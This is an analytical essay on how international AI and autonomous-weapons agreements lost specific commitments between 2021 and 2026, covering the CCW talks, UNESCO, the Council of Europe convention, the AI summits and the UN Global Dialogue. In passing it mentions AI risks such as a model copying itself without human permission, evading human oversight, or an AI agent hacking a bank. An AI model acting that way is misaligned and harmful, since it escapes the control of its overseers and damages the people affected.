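Suppose an army sends 20 drones to patrol 30 kilometres of road for six hours and destroy any enemy supply lorries they find. The drones choose which lorries to attack. After two hours, one drone destroys a lorry taking flour to a bakery.

The drones count as autonomous weapons under both the December wording and the final report. The army chose a category, "enemy supply lorries", and let the software select individual targets within it.

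Suppose the army instead sends the drones to destroy a particular convoy of 12 enemy lorries, which a reconnaissance aircraft photographed that morning. The December wording still covers the drones, because setting a target's parameters does not take a weapon outside the definition. Under the final report, the convoy looks like a "specific group of targets" that people picked themselves. The drones would therefore probably fall outside the definition and the rules that depend on it, even though they still have to find the convoy hours later and tell its lorries from the baker's.

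In the example of the first order, the software might have made the mistake because its developers had trained it on pictures of military lorries in a desert. The December text would have had them take its rules into account while designing and developing the drone. The July draft also called for testing in realistic and varied conditions, and for targeting functions that were "adequately predictable and reliable". The final report drops the references to development and reliability, which puts more of the burden on the commander who uses the weapon, who may know little about how it was trained.

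If the drone kept a record of what its sensors detected and how its software classified the lorry, investigators could find out whether the software, the order or the intelligence was at fault. The final report no longer includes traceability, so a government could follow every element of it and still buy a drone that keeps no such record.

The two texts also differ on what happens if the drones find no lorries and the software extends the search to the next road. The December text would have required a human to approve a significant change to the mission. According to France's delegate, states still had to work out limits on such changes after adopting the report.

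International humanitarian law, including its rules on distinction and precautions, would apply to the attack in every case. None of the drafts would have legally bound the army. They matter as a starting point for a later agreement, whose supporters now have to persuade states to restore wording they had provisionally accepted in December.

### The reasons of the United States, Russia and Turkey

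On 3 September, the American delegate presented his government's concerns as a "technical exercise". He said the text had to state rules of law accurately and make clear which paragraphs described something else. He pointed out that the states in the room had joined different treaties. The United States, for example, has never ratified Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty with detailed rules on attacks.

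This is a good reason to object to "shall" or "must" in a paragraph that goes beyond existing law, but it explains the deletion of reliability and ethics less well. In the December version, many of the practical measures came under a sentence about what states "should" do "in addition to their legal obligations", so a reader could hardly mistake them for existing law. States could have put the technical qualities under the same sentence.

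American policy at home may explain more, because a government that is rewriting its own rules has a reason to keep the old ones out of an international text. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Defense Department to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. The existing directive dates from 2023, under President Biden, and has several provisions similar to those that states deleted in Geneva, according to 凤凰网. The department had not published a new version by late September.

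At the preparatory meeting, the United States praised the report and asked for more work on how existing international humanitarian law applies. It wanted a multi-year mandate, more sessions each year and subgroups for legal and technical questions. In November it proposed a five-year timetable, according to HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. The subject is technical enough to justify more expert time, but five years is long enough for these weapons to become standard in armies.

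Russia's delegate was more direct, telling the preparatory meeting that IHL already applies fully to weapons that use AI and that he saw no convincing argument for preventive restrictions or prohibitions. He said these weapons have "big advantages" and could reduce the harm that war does. Russia wanted the expert group to remain "a forum for discussions" and, as at the Security Council, wanted each state to define human control for itself. If autonomous weapons do spare civilians, a requirement that they work reliably would seem to protect that advantage. Russia's stronger objection is to other governments defining how its army must control its weapons.

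Turkey, which is also not a party to Additional Protocol I, gave the fullest account of its reservations, in a statement its delegate read out a few hours before the report was adopted. It accepted the word "must" in several paragraphs only on the understanding that each state's duties depend on the treaties it has joined. It said its consent did not show that the paragraphs were customary international law, meaning rules that bind states because states generally follow them and regard them as legally required. It denied that human control has to be direct and constant, and said that nothing in the report should limit research and industry or require anyone to share source code or training data. It also said the group's work should not become a step towards a legally binding instrument.

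Turkey's point about customary law helps explain why governments fight over non-binding texts. Portugal and France reminded delegates on 3 September that they were not writing a treaty, and Portugal said this left extra room for flexibility. But courts and other governments can cite a consensus text years later as evidence of what states believe the law to be, so a careless "must" could contribute to an obligation that a state outside the relevant treaty never chose to accept.

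### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Treaty supporters arrived at the Review Conference on 16 November with a majority. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, called for a new protocol within a year. Løvold reported that about a dozen states supported that deadline, while a clear majority backed a legally binding protocol by 2028. His account of the week is the most detailed, but it is not neutral, because he works for Lex International, a fund that promotes a treaty.

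The conference stalled before noon on the first day. Russia stopped states from adopting an agenda by objecting to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, take part in the debate. The conference president, Julien Thoni of Switzerland, moved the discussion into private consultations, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. For much of the week states talked informally in private, and in a few public sessions they argued over procedure and the wording of paragraphs.

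The table follows the main proposal through the week, as Løvold reconstructed it.

| Time | What states would do | With what | Its content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate | A legally binding protocol | Rules on autonomous weapons, by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" | Mainly to "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules "where necessary" |
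| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" | To "specify" and "codify" IHL, with further rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A "protocol", then an "instrument" presumed to be a protocol, then an "instrument" without that presumption | In the last two versions, a mixture of binding and non-binding parts |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus" | "An instrument" | "Including prohibitions and restrictions" |
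| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | "An instrument" | No mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The "framework protocol" puzzled delegates because the CCW is already a framework for its five protocols, and nobody seemed to know how another framework would fit inside it. On Friday evening the delegates had to move to a smaller room upstairs because technicians needed the main assembly hall for the opening ceremony of the world chess championship match. According to HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, which relays reporting by the news agency AFP, delegates crowded around Russia's representative for a long time before midnight, and 15 of them later held whispered talks on a staircase.

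By two in the morning, the majority had made its first concession, accepting that the instrument might not be a binding treaty, in return for a commitment to negotiate prohibitions of some kind. Russia reportedly then objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and the majority gave those up too. Each concession may have looked small compared with the risk of having no mandate at all, but together they removed nearly everything specific from the proposal.

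States kept the deadline, agreeing to finish within two years, which was close to what the majority had asked for and much sooner than the United States had wanted. The expert group will develop the instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). CCW states would then decide, again by consensus.

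### How procedure favoured the objectors

Under the consensus rule, every state at the two meetings had the same formal veto, but a veto gives more leverage to a government that minds failure less. On 3 September Switzerland's delegate warned that further "deletion or dilution" could endanger the whole package. Brazil called more dilution "untenable", and Belgium said that the only way to build from there was up. By the early hours of 5 September all three had accepted a report with further deletions. Blocking it would have left them with no agreed text to take to the Review Conference, and they needed one more than Russia or the United States did.

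Square brackets make this advantage easier to use. Drafters put them around wording that at least one state has not accepted. A state can object without giving anything up, but removing the brackets requires everyone's agreement. By Thursday evening of the November meeting, all the operative parts of the majority's proposal were in brackets, and its supporters had to offer concessions to recover their own wording. That day Russia also used up time by demanding changes to passages in the draft report unrelated to autonomous weapons.

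A large legal team can produce changes faster than a small delegation can assess them. According to the Post's investigation, the United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers to the closed drafting in September, nearly twice as many people as most other delegations. Smaller delegations struggled to keep up. A diplomat alone has to judge within minutes whether "control and human judgment" means the same as "human judgement and control". If she is unsure, she can either delay 127 other states while she consults her capital or accept the change.

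ICRC lawyers and campaigners have followed the subject for years, and small delegations lose the chance to consult them in the room when observers are excluded. Excluding observers also makes it harder to tell which government demanded a change. In September, states made the largest cuts after civil society had left and while the UN's cameras were off. Campaigners suggested that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine, while Russia accused the EU of politicising the talks.

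Russia had done this before. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that in November 2024 Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure for a CCW meeting unless states restricted observers, so the states held the whole meeting informally. Stop Killer Robots' *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road* describes an earlier session of the expert group, at which the chair sent observers out at Russia's request, although many states objected. Delegates settled that session's report at one in the morning.

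Closed talks are also useful because a diplomat can test a compromise without having to defend it at home the next day. In den Bosch moved the paragraphs on human control to an informal evening session on 3 September because he thought it was a better setting for dealing with them as a package. But the same privacy also protects a government that wants to delete a popular safeguard without explaining why.

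Negotiating late into the night favours the states that can wait. On 4 September, in den Bosch proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic convention under which the official time stands still while delegates keep working. The report is therefore dated 4 September, although states finished it in the early hours of the next day. In November they also ran past the Friday deadline. By three in the morning, a tired majority had to choose between accepting the wording on the screen and leaving without an agreed text.

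The last technique, citing a lack of instructions, is almost impossible to counter. In November Russia's head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow allowing him to agree to "negotiations" of any kind. Other delegates could not persuade him, because the decision was not his, and they could not check whether his claim was true. They could either wait for an answer from Moscow or replace the word.

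### Who else resisted a treaty

Accounts disagree about how isolated Russia was. A diplomat told AFP on the last night that only one delegation was actively opposing negotiations. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, said that "nobody's innocent", and suggested that other countries were behind Russia. Thoni said afterwards that "some delegations" had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. (The newspaper uses "develop" for the verb that Løvold gives as "elaborate".)

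The Insider, a Russian news site, relayed a Guardian report that Britain, France, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Turkey wanted only a politically binding document. The report fits Turkey's statement in September and is compatible with Britain's statement, which welcomed further work and a new mandate but did not mention binding rules.

It fits France less well. At the preparatory meeting, France's delegate said the next mandate could be to negotiate an instrument, while recognising that others might disagree. During the conference, France sought support for a text with both binding and non-binding parts. Switzerland said it was open to such a combination but still wanted a legally binding instrument, so support for the idea does not by itself show that a government opposes a treaty. Perhaps France changed its position during the week, or reporters described the same compromise in different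 ways. Germany's position is harder to judge. It had joined France, Belgium and Singapore in a working paper on the next steps, but only the Guardian's account describes its preference on legal status.

China and India avoided the most visible disputes. China asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate" without saying what it should contain. India wanted enough time to deliberate further and warned against stigmatising new technology. Neither seems to have needed to object openly while Russia was doing so. The closed sessions make it impossible to know whether either would have blocked a treaty mandate if Russia had accepted one.

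### Two readings of the November mandate

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that the way to a legally binding instrument was "still open". She conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, because Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Thoni stressed that, after more than ten years of discussion, the CCW had agreed to start work on an international instrument.

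The campaign Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate". Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher who founded the Future of Life Institute, said states had decided that it was enough "to just talk about the issue". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Nakamitsu was disappointed that arguments over procedure that week had prevented states from reviewing how well they were carrying out the CCW, at a time of rising civilian casualties.

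The two sides are comparing the mandate with different texts. It lost the legal form, the content and the verb of the majority's proposal, but it is a modest advance on the previous mandate. Under the old mandate, the expert group was to "consider and formulate" a set of elements, wording that somebody tried to restore on Thursday. Under the new one, the group is to produce an instrument by a deadline and recommend whether it should be binding. A government that wants delay will find it a little harder to argue in 2028 that nobody meant to produce an agreement, though it will still be able to object to a binding one.

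The CCW's consensus rule does not prevent binding agreements, although some critics think the CCW cannot produce one. A comment under Løvold's article blames the rule for the CCW having "achieved nothing of substance since 1995", the year of the ban on blinding lasers. In fact, CCW states tightened their rules on landmines in 1996, and in 2003 they adopted by consensus a legally binding protocol on explosive remnants of war, which took effect in 2006. It makes parties responsible for clearing unexploded shells and bombs from territory they control after a conflict, and asks those that fired the munitions to help where feasible. But the protocol deals mainly with what happens after the fighting and did not require any army to give up a weapon, whereas a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would.

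## What happened to specific commitments in general AI agreements

Negotiators of civilian AI agreements have had fewer all-night arguments over single words than those in the autonomous weapons talks, partly because drafters rarely proposed a firm prohibition to governments. Specific commitments disappeared in other ways. Drafters widened the agenda until a dangerous use of AI was one subject among dozens. They chose softer verbs, asking states to "assess" the need for a ban instead of imposing one. They also replaced proposals that had pointed towards a rule with processes, such as a yearly meeting.

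A softer verb keeps the subject in the text, where campaigners can quote it and later negotiators can strengthen it. A process can still lead to a rule if the people running it have the power to make decisions. A wider agenda is the hardest of these changes to resist, because nobody has to oppose the topic that drops out, and the topics that replace it usually matter a great deal to someone.

### UNESCO's sentence on social scoring

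Paragraph 26 of UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics contains one of the most specific sentences in any worldwide AI text, which is that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". UNESCO's then 193 member states, including China and Russia, adopted the recommendation in November 2021. The United States had left the organisation in 2018. Renata Dwan told Goldberg that the recommendation still has wider support among governments than any other set of principles on AI ethics.

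The sentence probably stayed in the text because it required so little of governments. "Should not" is advice, no government had to sign or ratify anything, and the recommendation defines neither practice. A state with cameras across its capital can call them targeted policing. China's national social credit system relies largely on company records and on blacklists of people who ignore court orders, and less on scores that AI calculates for individuals, so the Chinese government can argue that the sentence does not apply to the system. In March 2025 the government announced 23 measures to develop the system further.

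The European Union, by contrast, turned the advice on social scoring into an enforceable ban that defines the practice and sets fines for violations. Yet Hungary, a member of both the EU and UNESCO, changed its law in March 2025 to let police use facial recognition to identify people at banned assemblies, including Budapest's Pride march.

UNESCO's follow-up has mostly focused on preparation. Dozens of governments have used its "readiness assessment", which examines a country's laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure. The assessment can reveal that a country has no law on facial recognition, but the police can keep using the technology in the meantime. The wording stayed strong, but the commitment weakened in how governments applied it.

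### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, set out to write binding rules on AI. In December 2021 its preparatory committee recommended that a treaty provide for full or partial bans on AI applications that posed an unacceptable risk to human rights. It singled out two for attention: biometric systems that lead to mass surveillance, and social scoring that decides who gets essential services.

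Negotiators wanted a treaty that countries outside Europe would join, so the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel took part in the talks. The table compares earlier proposals with the text that the Council's ministers adopted in May 2024.

| Subject | Earlier proposal | Adopted convention |
|---|---|---|
| Private companies | January 2023 draft: the same rules for public and private actors | Full rules for public authorities and those acting for them; parties must "address risks and impacts" from other private actors |
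| Security | January 2023 draft: national defence excluded | National defence excluded, and no duty to apply the convention to activities protecting "national security interests" |
| Bans | 2021 committee: provision for bans, with two candidates named | Each party "shall assess the need for a moratorium or ban" |

The clause on companies was mainly a concession to the United States, which wanted the treaty to cover the public sector and let each government decide whether to extend it further. Britain, Canada, Japan and Israel reportedly supported the American position. Under the compromise, each party declares whether it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". If a shopping centre uses AI to guess its visitors' emotions, the government's choice determines whether the convention's detailed duties apply to the owner.

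The security exemption suited European governments too, because the EU was writing a similar one into its AI Act. The exemption includes an "understanding" that exempt activities will respect human rights law, which those states already had to obey.

The adopted clause on bans requires governments to carry out a review instead of imposing a prohibition. A ban on emotion-reading software would make a police force stop using it in interviews. Under the adopted wording, the interior ministry can commission a review, conclude that existing safeguards are good enough, and keep the software. A neighbouring government can review the same product and outlaw it, and both would comply with the clause. The convention also names no uses that are incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, leaving each party to say which ones it "considers" to be so.

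The concessions attracted the states they were meant for. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU signed the convention on the first day, 5 September 2024, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. By the end of the convention's first year, the EU and more than a dozen states had signed it, but none had ratified it. It needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council of Europe members.

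This trade of strictness for participation looks better than the one at the military AI summit in A Coruña, where mild wording did not get the United States or China to join. But the American administration that obtained the concessions left office less than five months after signing. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts the convention among several steps by which earlier administrations accepted a role for international institutions, and says the second Trump administration seems to have abandoned that approach. The exemptions stay in the convention whether or not the United States ever ratifies it, and every other party can use them.

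### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The name of the AI summits that Britain began in 2023 changed each time, and the focus of their declarations changed with it. Britain held an AI Safety Summit, South Korea an AI Seoul Summit, France an AI Action Summit and India an AI Impact Summit.

| Summit | Countries endorsing | United States | China | Severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28, and the EU | Yes | Yes | Potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
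| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27, and the EU | Yes | No | Names help with chemical or biological weapons and evasion of human oversight; plans work on risk thresholds |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 | No | Yes | No catastrophic risk named |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 | Yes | Yes | Calls for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI, through voluntary initiatives |

The Seoul statement is the clearest case of a general AI text becoming more specific. The Bletchley Declaration had described catastrophic harm in broad terms, but ministers in Seoul listed capabilities that worried them, including a model's ability to copy itself without human permission. They also agreed to work on thresholds at which risks would be severe unless developers reduced them, in time for the next summit. Such thresholds would have been conditional limits rather than red lines, but a drafter could have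 started from them.

The Paris statement contained no such thresholds. It dealt with access to AI, jobs, energy use and the public interest, and mentioned safety mainly as one adjective in a list. No state had to argue publicly against the thresholds, because the host had moved the agenda to other topics. The British government declined to sign, partly because it found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little on national security. The United States also refused, but for nearly the opposite reason. Its vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation in his speech there.

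Three times as many countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration as the Bletchley one. These were the only two of the four texts that both the United States and China accepted. The Bletchley declaration recorded a shared worry, and the New Delhi declaration contained no concrete commitments. The change of administration in the United States and the politics of each host also affected which texts the two countries accepted. Vagueness alone does not explain their choices, since the United States refused the Paris statement, which was also vague.

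There is a serious case for the wider agenda. Many of the governments that joined in Paris and New Delhi had not helped write the earlier texts, and they wanted to talk about access. Guterres told the New Delhi summit that a few wealthy countries or billionaires could not determine AI's future alone, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026). A declaration about catastrophic risk from models that only a few countries can build gives the others little to do. Still, Oweke, who previously represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, credits an early summit text, the Bletchley Declaration, with giving governments a common vocabulary for the risks of the most advanced models (*The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*).

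The organisers could have widened the agenda and still kept the thresholds in a separate text for the states willing to sign it, as Seoul did when it produced more than one document. After New Delhi, Global Partners Digital warned that AI governance was drifting into a void. It recalled that phrase in *Drawing the Line* (2026) and proposed red lines as a realistic way out.

### The Global Digital Compact and resolution 79/325

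In May 2023, Guterres published his ideas for the UN's Global Digital Compact, including prohibitions on technological applications whose effects could not be justified under human rights law. The compact that world leaders adopted on 22 September 2024 prohibits no type of AI system. Its main commitments on AI governance were to create a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue.

The General Assembly can vote, so a Russian threat to block the compact does not explain the difference. When Russia tried to amend the wider agreement containing the compact on the day of adoption, the Assembly decided by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider the amendment. But by then negotiators had spent months seeking general agreement, which had shaped the text. The compact was bound to be broad because it made room for two sets of concerns. According to Dwan, Western governments and civil society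 had first treated AI mainly as a human rights issue, while developing countries wanted to discuss what it could do for development after a recession and a pandemic.

The Assembly had come closer to a red line six months earlier. In March 2024 it adopted, without a vote, a resolution drafted by the United States that called on states to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot be operated in line with human rights law. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions cite the resolution as a precedent and say it "explicitly" supports prohibitions. This slightly overstates what the resolution does. Its wording is strong, but it names no system, so each government can decide that its own systems comply.

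An earlier proposal for the Dialogue was also more ambitious than the final text. In September 2024 the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts appointed by Guterres, recommended regular policy talks that would "work towards a multilateral AI governance framework", in CSIS's summary. Spain and Costa Rica then led months of negotiations on the details, and the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025. The resolution left out the goal of a framework. It makes the Dialogue a platform to "discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned" and facilitate open discussions, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.

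Governments would no longer have a text to agree on at the first meeting. Instead, the two co-chairs would write a summary. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) describes the aim as coordination and consensus "on certain issues while avoiding others".

The scientific panel has a similar limit. Its assessments are supposed to inform policy without prescribing it. According to Tanner and colleagues, the panel's co-chairs chose not to recommend policies in their first report because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. Guterres expected the panel to supply evidence and the Dialogue to supply direction. Neither is responsible for drafting rules, so another body would still have to propose any prohibition that the evidence supported.

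Issuing a summary was more practical than negotiating a text, which would have taken months and, if states insisted on consensus, given the United States a veto. A summary can record that 90 governments want a ban and 12 do not, which a consensus text can't. It also lets reluctant governments attend without fearing what they might have to accept.

That did not win the United States over. It had let the resolution pass without a vote, but a month later its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. CSIS calls the resolution a "minimum common denominator" text, and even with terms that weak, American participation was limited. Washington sent an adviser from Kratsios's office to speak in Geneva, and the speech emphasised adoption and economic growth.

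The resolution also excludes military AI. States generally prefer to discuss it in security forums, where they send different officials and guard their secrets more closely. But the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention exclude it for much the same reason, and the autonomous weapons talks cover only one military use. An AI system that helps an intelligence service track millions of people could fall outside all four of these agreements and talks. Chatham House also asked how the Dialogue would treat technology with both civilian and military uses, which includes nearly every advanced model.

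### The Global Dialogue of July 2026

Delegations from 163 countries attended the Dialogue's first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. In May, the Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) had advised the Dialogue to issue recommendations on "prohibited AI practices and use cases".

Red lines were the second of the four priorities that Guterres set out in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. "Human rights are not negotiable," he said. He said that AI must never strip away dignity or entrench discrimination, and that in justice, healthcare and policing "humans must decide — and answer". He did not name a system for states to ban under this heading. He also did not specify what deciding involves, so a judge who approves a program's recommendation after ten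 seconds has formally decided.

Guterres was much more definite about autonomous weapons, which he said international law must ban. But he acknowledged in the same speech that the Dialogue was about civilian AI, so the meeting had no mandate to discuss the most specific prohibition he requested.

Governments did not share a basis for other prohibitions. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on an international law blog, compared their written statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI "grounded in international human rights law". The statement by the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Neither did the statements by Turkey, Japan and a group of states promoting help with AI skills. An omission from a short statement does not prove that a government opposes the idea, and Japan has supported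 human rights language elsewhere. But almost every red line that campaigners proposed rested on human rights law. The post found that access to AI was the recurring theme most likely to produce commitments.

Time was also short. The agenda had four broad themes: the opportunities and effects of AI, unequal access to it, safety, and human rights. The safety session lasted just under three hours. Three-minute statements from all 163 delegations would have taken more than eight hours.

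Much of that session was about how different national rules could work together. A facilitator from the World Intellectual Property Organization compared AI rules to electrical plugs, which differ between countries but work with adapters, and said harmonising the rules was "neither realistic nor entirely necessary", according to the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. The session's Costa Rican co-chair proposed "minimal viable interoperability" before the 2027 meeting. Governments would agree on shared terms, comparable categories of risk, consistent documentation and compatible ways of reporting incidents, and later start recognising each other's tests.

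Syed Ahmed of the technology company Infosys told delegates that his firm had tried to use AI to match the requirements of different rulebooks and found it hard. He said that "transparency" in one international standard means that a company can explain its model's output, while under EU law it means keeping logs and other evidence. States that can't agree on what such words mean will struggle to write a common prohibition, so the Costa Rican plan could be useful groundwork. But it works only between rules that already exist. If one country bans social scoring and its neighbour runs a scoring system, the neighbour can continue the practice even if the two countries' documents are compatible.

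### What survived into the co-chairs' summary

The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's technology office (ODET), lists the four areas where they saw "emerging convergence": AI's promise for development, persistent gaps between countries, the protection of human rights and especially of children, and the need for international cooperation. None of the four specifies a use of AI that states should prohibit.

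The wording on human rights also became softer. Guterres had called them not negotiable, but in the summary's area of convergence, respecting, protecting and promoting them "must be considered throughout the AI life cycle". A ministry could meet that requirement by considering human rights and still buy a surveillance system that violates them.

Five civil society coalitions had asked the co-chairs for much more in their report of 31 July. They wanted the summary to call for "clear prohibitions or moratoria" and to give examples on which agreement existed or was emerging:

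- biometric mass surveillance
- social scoring that leads to people being treated badly
- manipulative or deceptive design
- AI systems that enable lethal force, or that make targeting decisions without meaningful human control
- systems that add meaningfully to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats

Including military examples on the list was optimistic, given the Dialogue's mandate. The other examples show how far the coalitions' list was from the co-chairs' areas of convergence. The coalitions saw existing human rights law as a reason to name forbidden uses, while the co-chairs listed it as a subject for attention.

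The co-chairs could have reported a demand that only some governments supported, because a summary does not require general agreement. Instead, they presented their main findings as points on which views converged. They had reason to be cautious, since their successors would need cooperation from every region, and a summary that appeared to take sides could have led some governments to skip the second session.

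Supporters of red lines were also still working out what the term should mean. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) records that participants in a session on red lines, at a meeting in Geneva the day after the Dialogue, stressed the need for a shared definition based on human rights law. The day before the co-chairs published their summary, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked governments that host AI companies or take part in their supply chains to agree on common limits, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). That group is much smaller than the UN's membership, and it includes the states that could enforce a limit on developers.

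The second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a somewhat stronger task, as its co-chairs are expected to work towards "common understandings" on priority areas, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). They may not get another chance soon. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues pointed out that the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, while the panel has a three-year term.

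### More specific wording on children

General AI texts have become more precise about child protection. In June 2026 leaders of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, called for age-appropriate AI systems and coordinated measures against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. In Geneva, Guterres proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge with three rules for any system that a child can reach. Companies would have to test the system for risks to children before deployment, under independent oversight. They would have to prevent it from generating sexual images of children, and detect, report and remove any that appear. When a child shows signs of distress, the system would have to stop and connect the child to human support.

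The first rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, which governments have been reluctant to do for advanced models in general. The second is close to a true red line because it prohibits a specific act regardless of the benefits.

Few governments or companies want to defend the conduct, and many countries already outlaw images of child abuse however they are made, so a state gives up very little by agreeing. Users can also find violations without access to a laboratory. But the pledge is voluntary and addresses companies, so for now it creates more pressure than legal obligation. *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) reports that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, urged governments and companies to act on children's safety without waiting for all 193 member states to agree on a framework.

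### The Barbados summit

Guterres made his last major attempt on 23 November 2026, at the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which he hosted with Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados. He called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, and Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* lists what it would include:

- shared safety measures
- common approaches to testing
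- clear safeguards and standards
- basic transparency requirements
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- help for every country to put these into practice

The framework's content is more specific than the areas of convergence from July. Independent evaluation of advanced models would be a real change for developers that now choose their own testers. Governments would also report serious incidents across borders. Yet the framework contains no prohibition, and Guterres described it as a way to connect national approaches without a single model for everyone, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

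Reports differ on how much Guterres asked of states. In Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”*, which relays the news agency AFP, he asks them to develop the framework within the next year. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* quotes him at the closing press conference asking them to "begin discussions" on one, a weaker request that a government could satisfy with a single meeting.

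The organisers had planned no negotiated outcome. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said beforehand that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. He saw it as a structure in which countries could build their own ability to test systems and handle incidents. High-income countries have about 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. For the government of a low-income country, help with testing may be worth more than a prohibition it cannot check.

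Mottley wanted firmer commitments. She said that an AI laboratory should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that companies selling models to her government should have to give it an off switch. Both demands would place a specific obligation on an identifiable company. Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, has little bargaining power to secure these terms alone, though a group of buyers might do better.

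The promises to developing countries have weakened along with the safety rules. In 2024 the UN's advisory body recommended a global fund for AI, and the Global Digital Compact responded by asking Guterres to develop "innovative voluntary financing options". By the Barbados meeting, the proposed fund had an initial target of about three billion dollars, but the closing statement named no donors. According to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*, the statement was a political appeal by the hosts, without firm financial pledges, and there was no evidence of a commitment from Washington or Beijing.

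Guterres leaves office at the end of December. He said he would recommend that his successor pay particular attention to controlling AI, but the successor will decide how hard to push for the framework. After the New York session in May, governments will have less than seven months to finish it.

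## Why some earlier technology bans were agreed and others were not

CCW states have only once banned a weapon by consensus before armies deployed it, when they banned blinding laser weapons in 1995. The United States had opposed the ban until three weeks before the conference. Governments also agreed to give up biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. In 2005 they failed to ban the cloning of babies, although almost none of them wanted to allow it.

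### Blinding lasers, 1995

Sweden raised the danger of blinding lasers at Red Cross meetings in the mid-1970s, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014). In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked governments to declare the use of laser weapons against people illegal. Doswald-Beck, a Red Cross lawyer, recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that a few states interested in such weapons objected and most others thought the subject was science fiction. Opponents also argued that it was better to be blinded than killed.

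By January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol and only the United States opposed having one at all. Its delegate said that the difficulties for legitimate military lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits", according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. Britain and France accepted a ban in principle but had a similar worry, because soldiers use lasers to measure distances and guide weapons, and these lasers can blind people by accident.

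Two products made the danger of blinding lasers harder to dismiss. In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco advertised a "Portable Laser Disturber" that could "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that was meant to disrupt optical equipment but could also blind people permanently from up to a kilometre away. Human Rights Watch published a report on the American systems in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the defense secretary, William Perry, in July. On 1 September Perry announced that his department prohibited lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness and supported negotiations on a ban.

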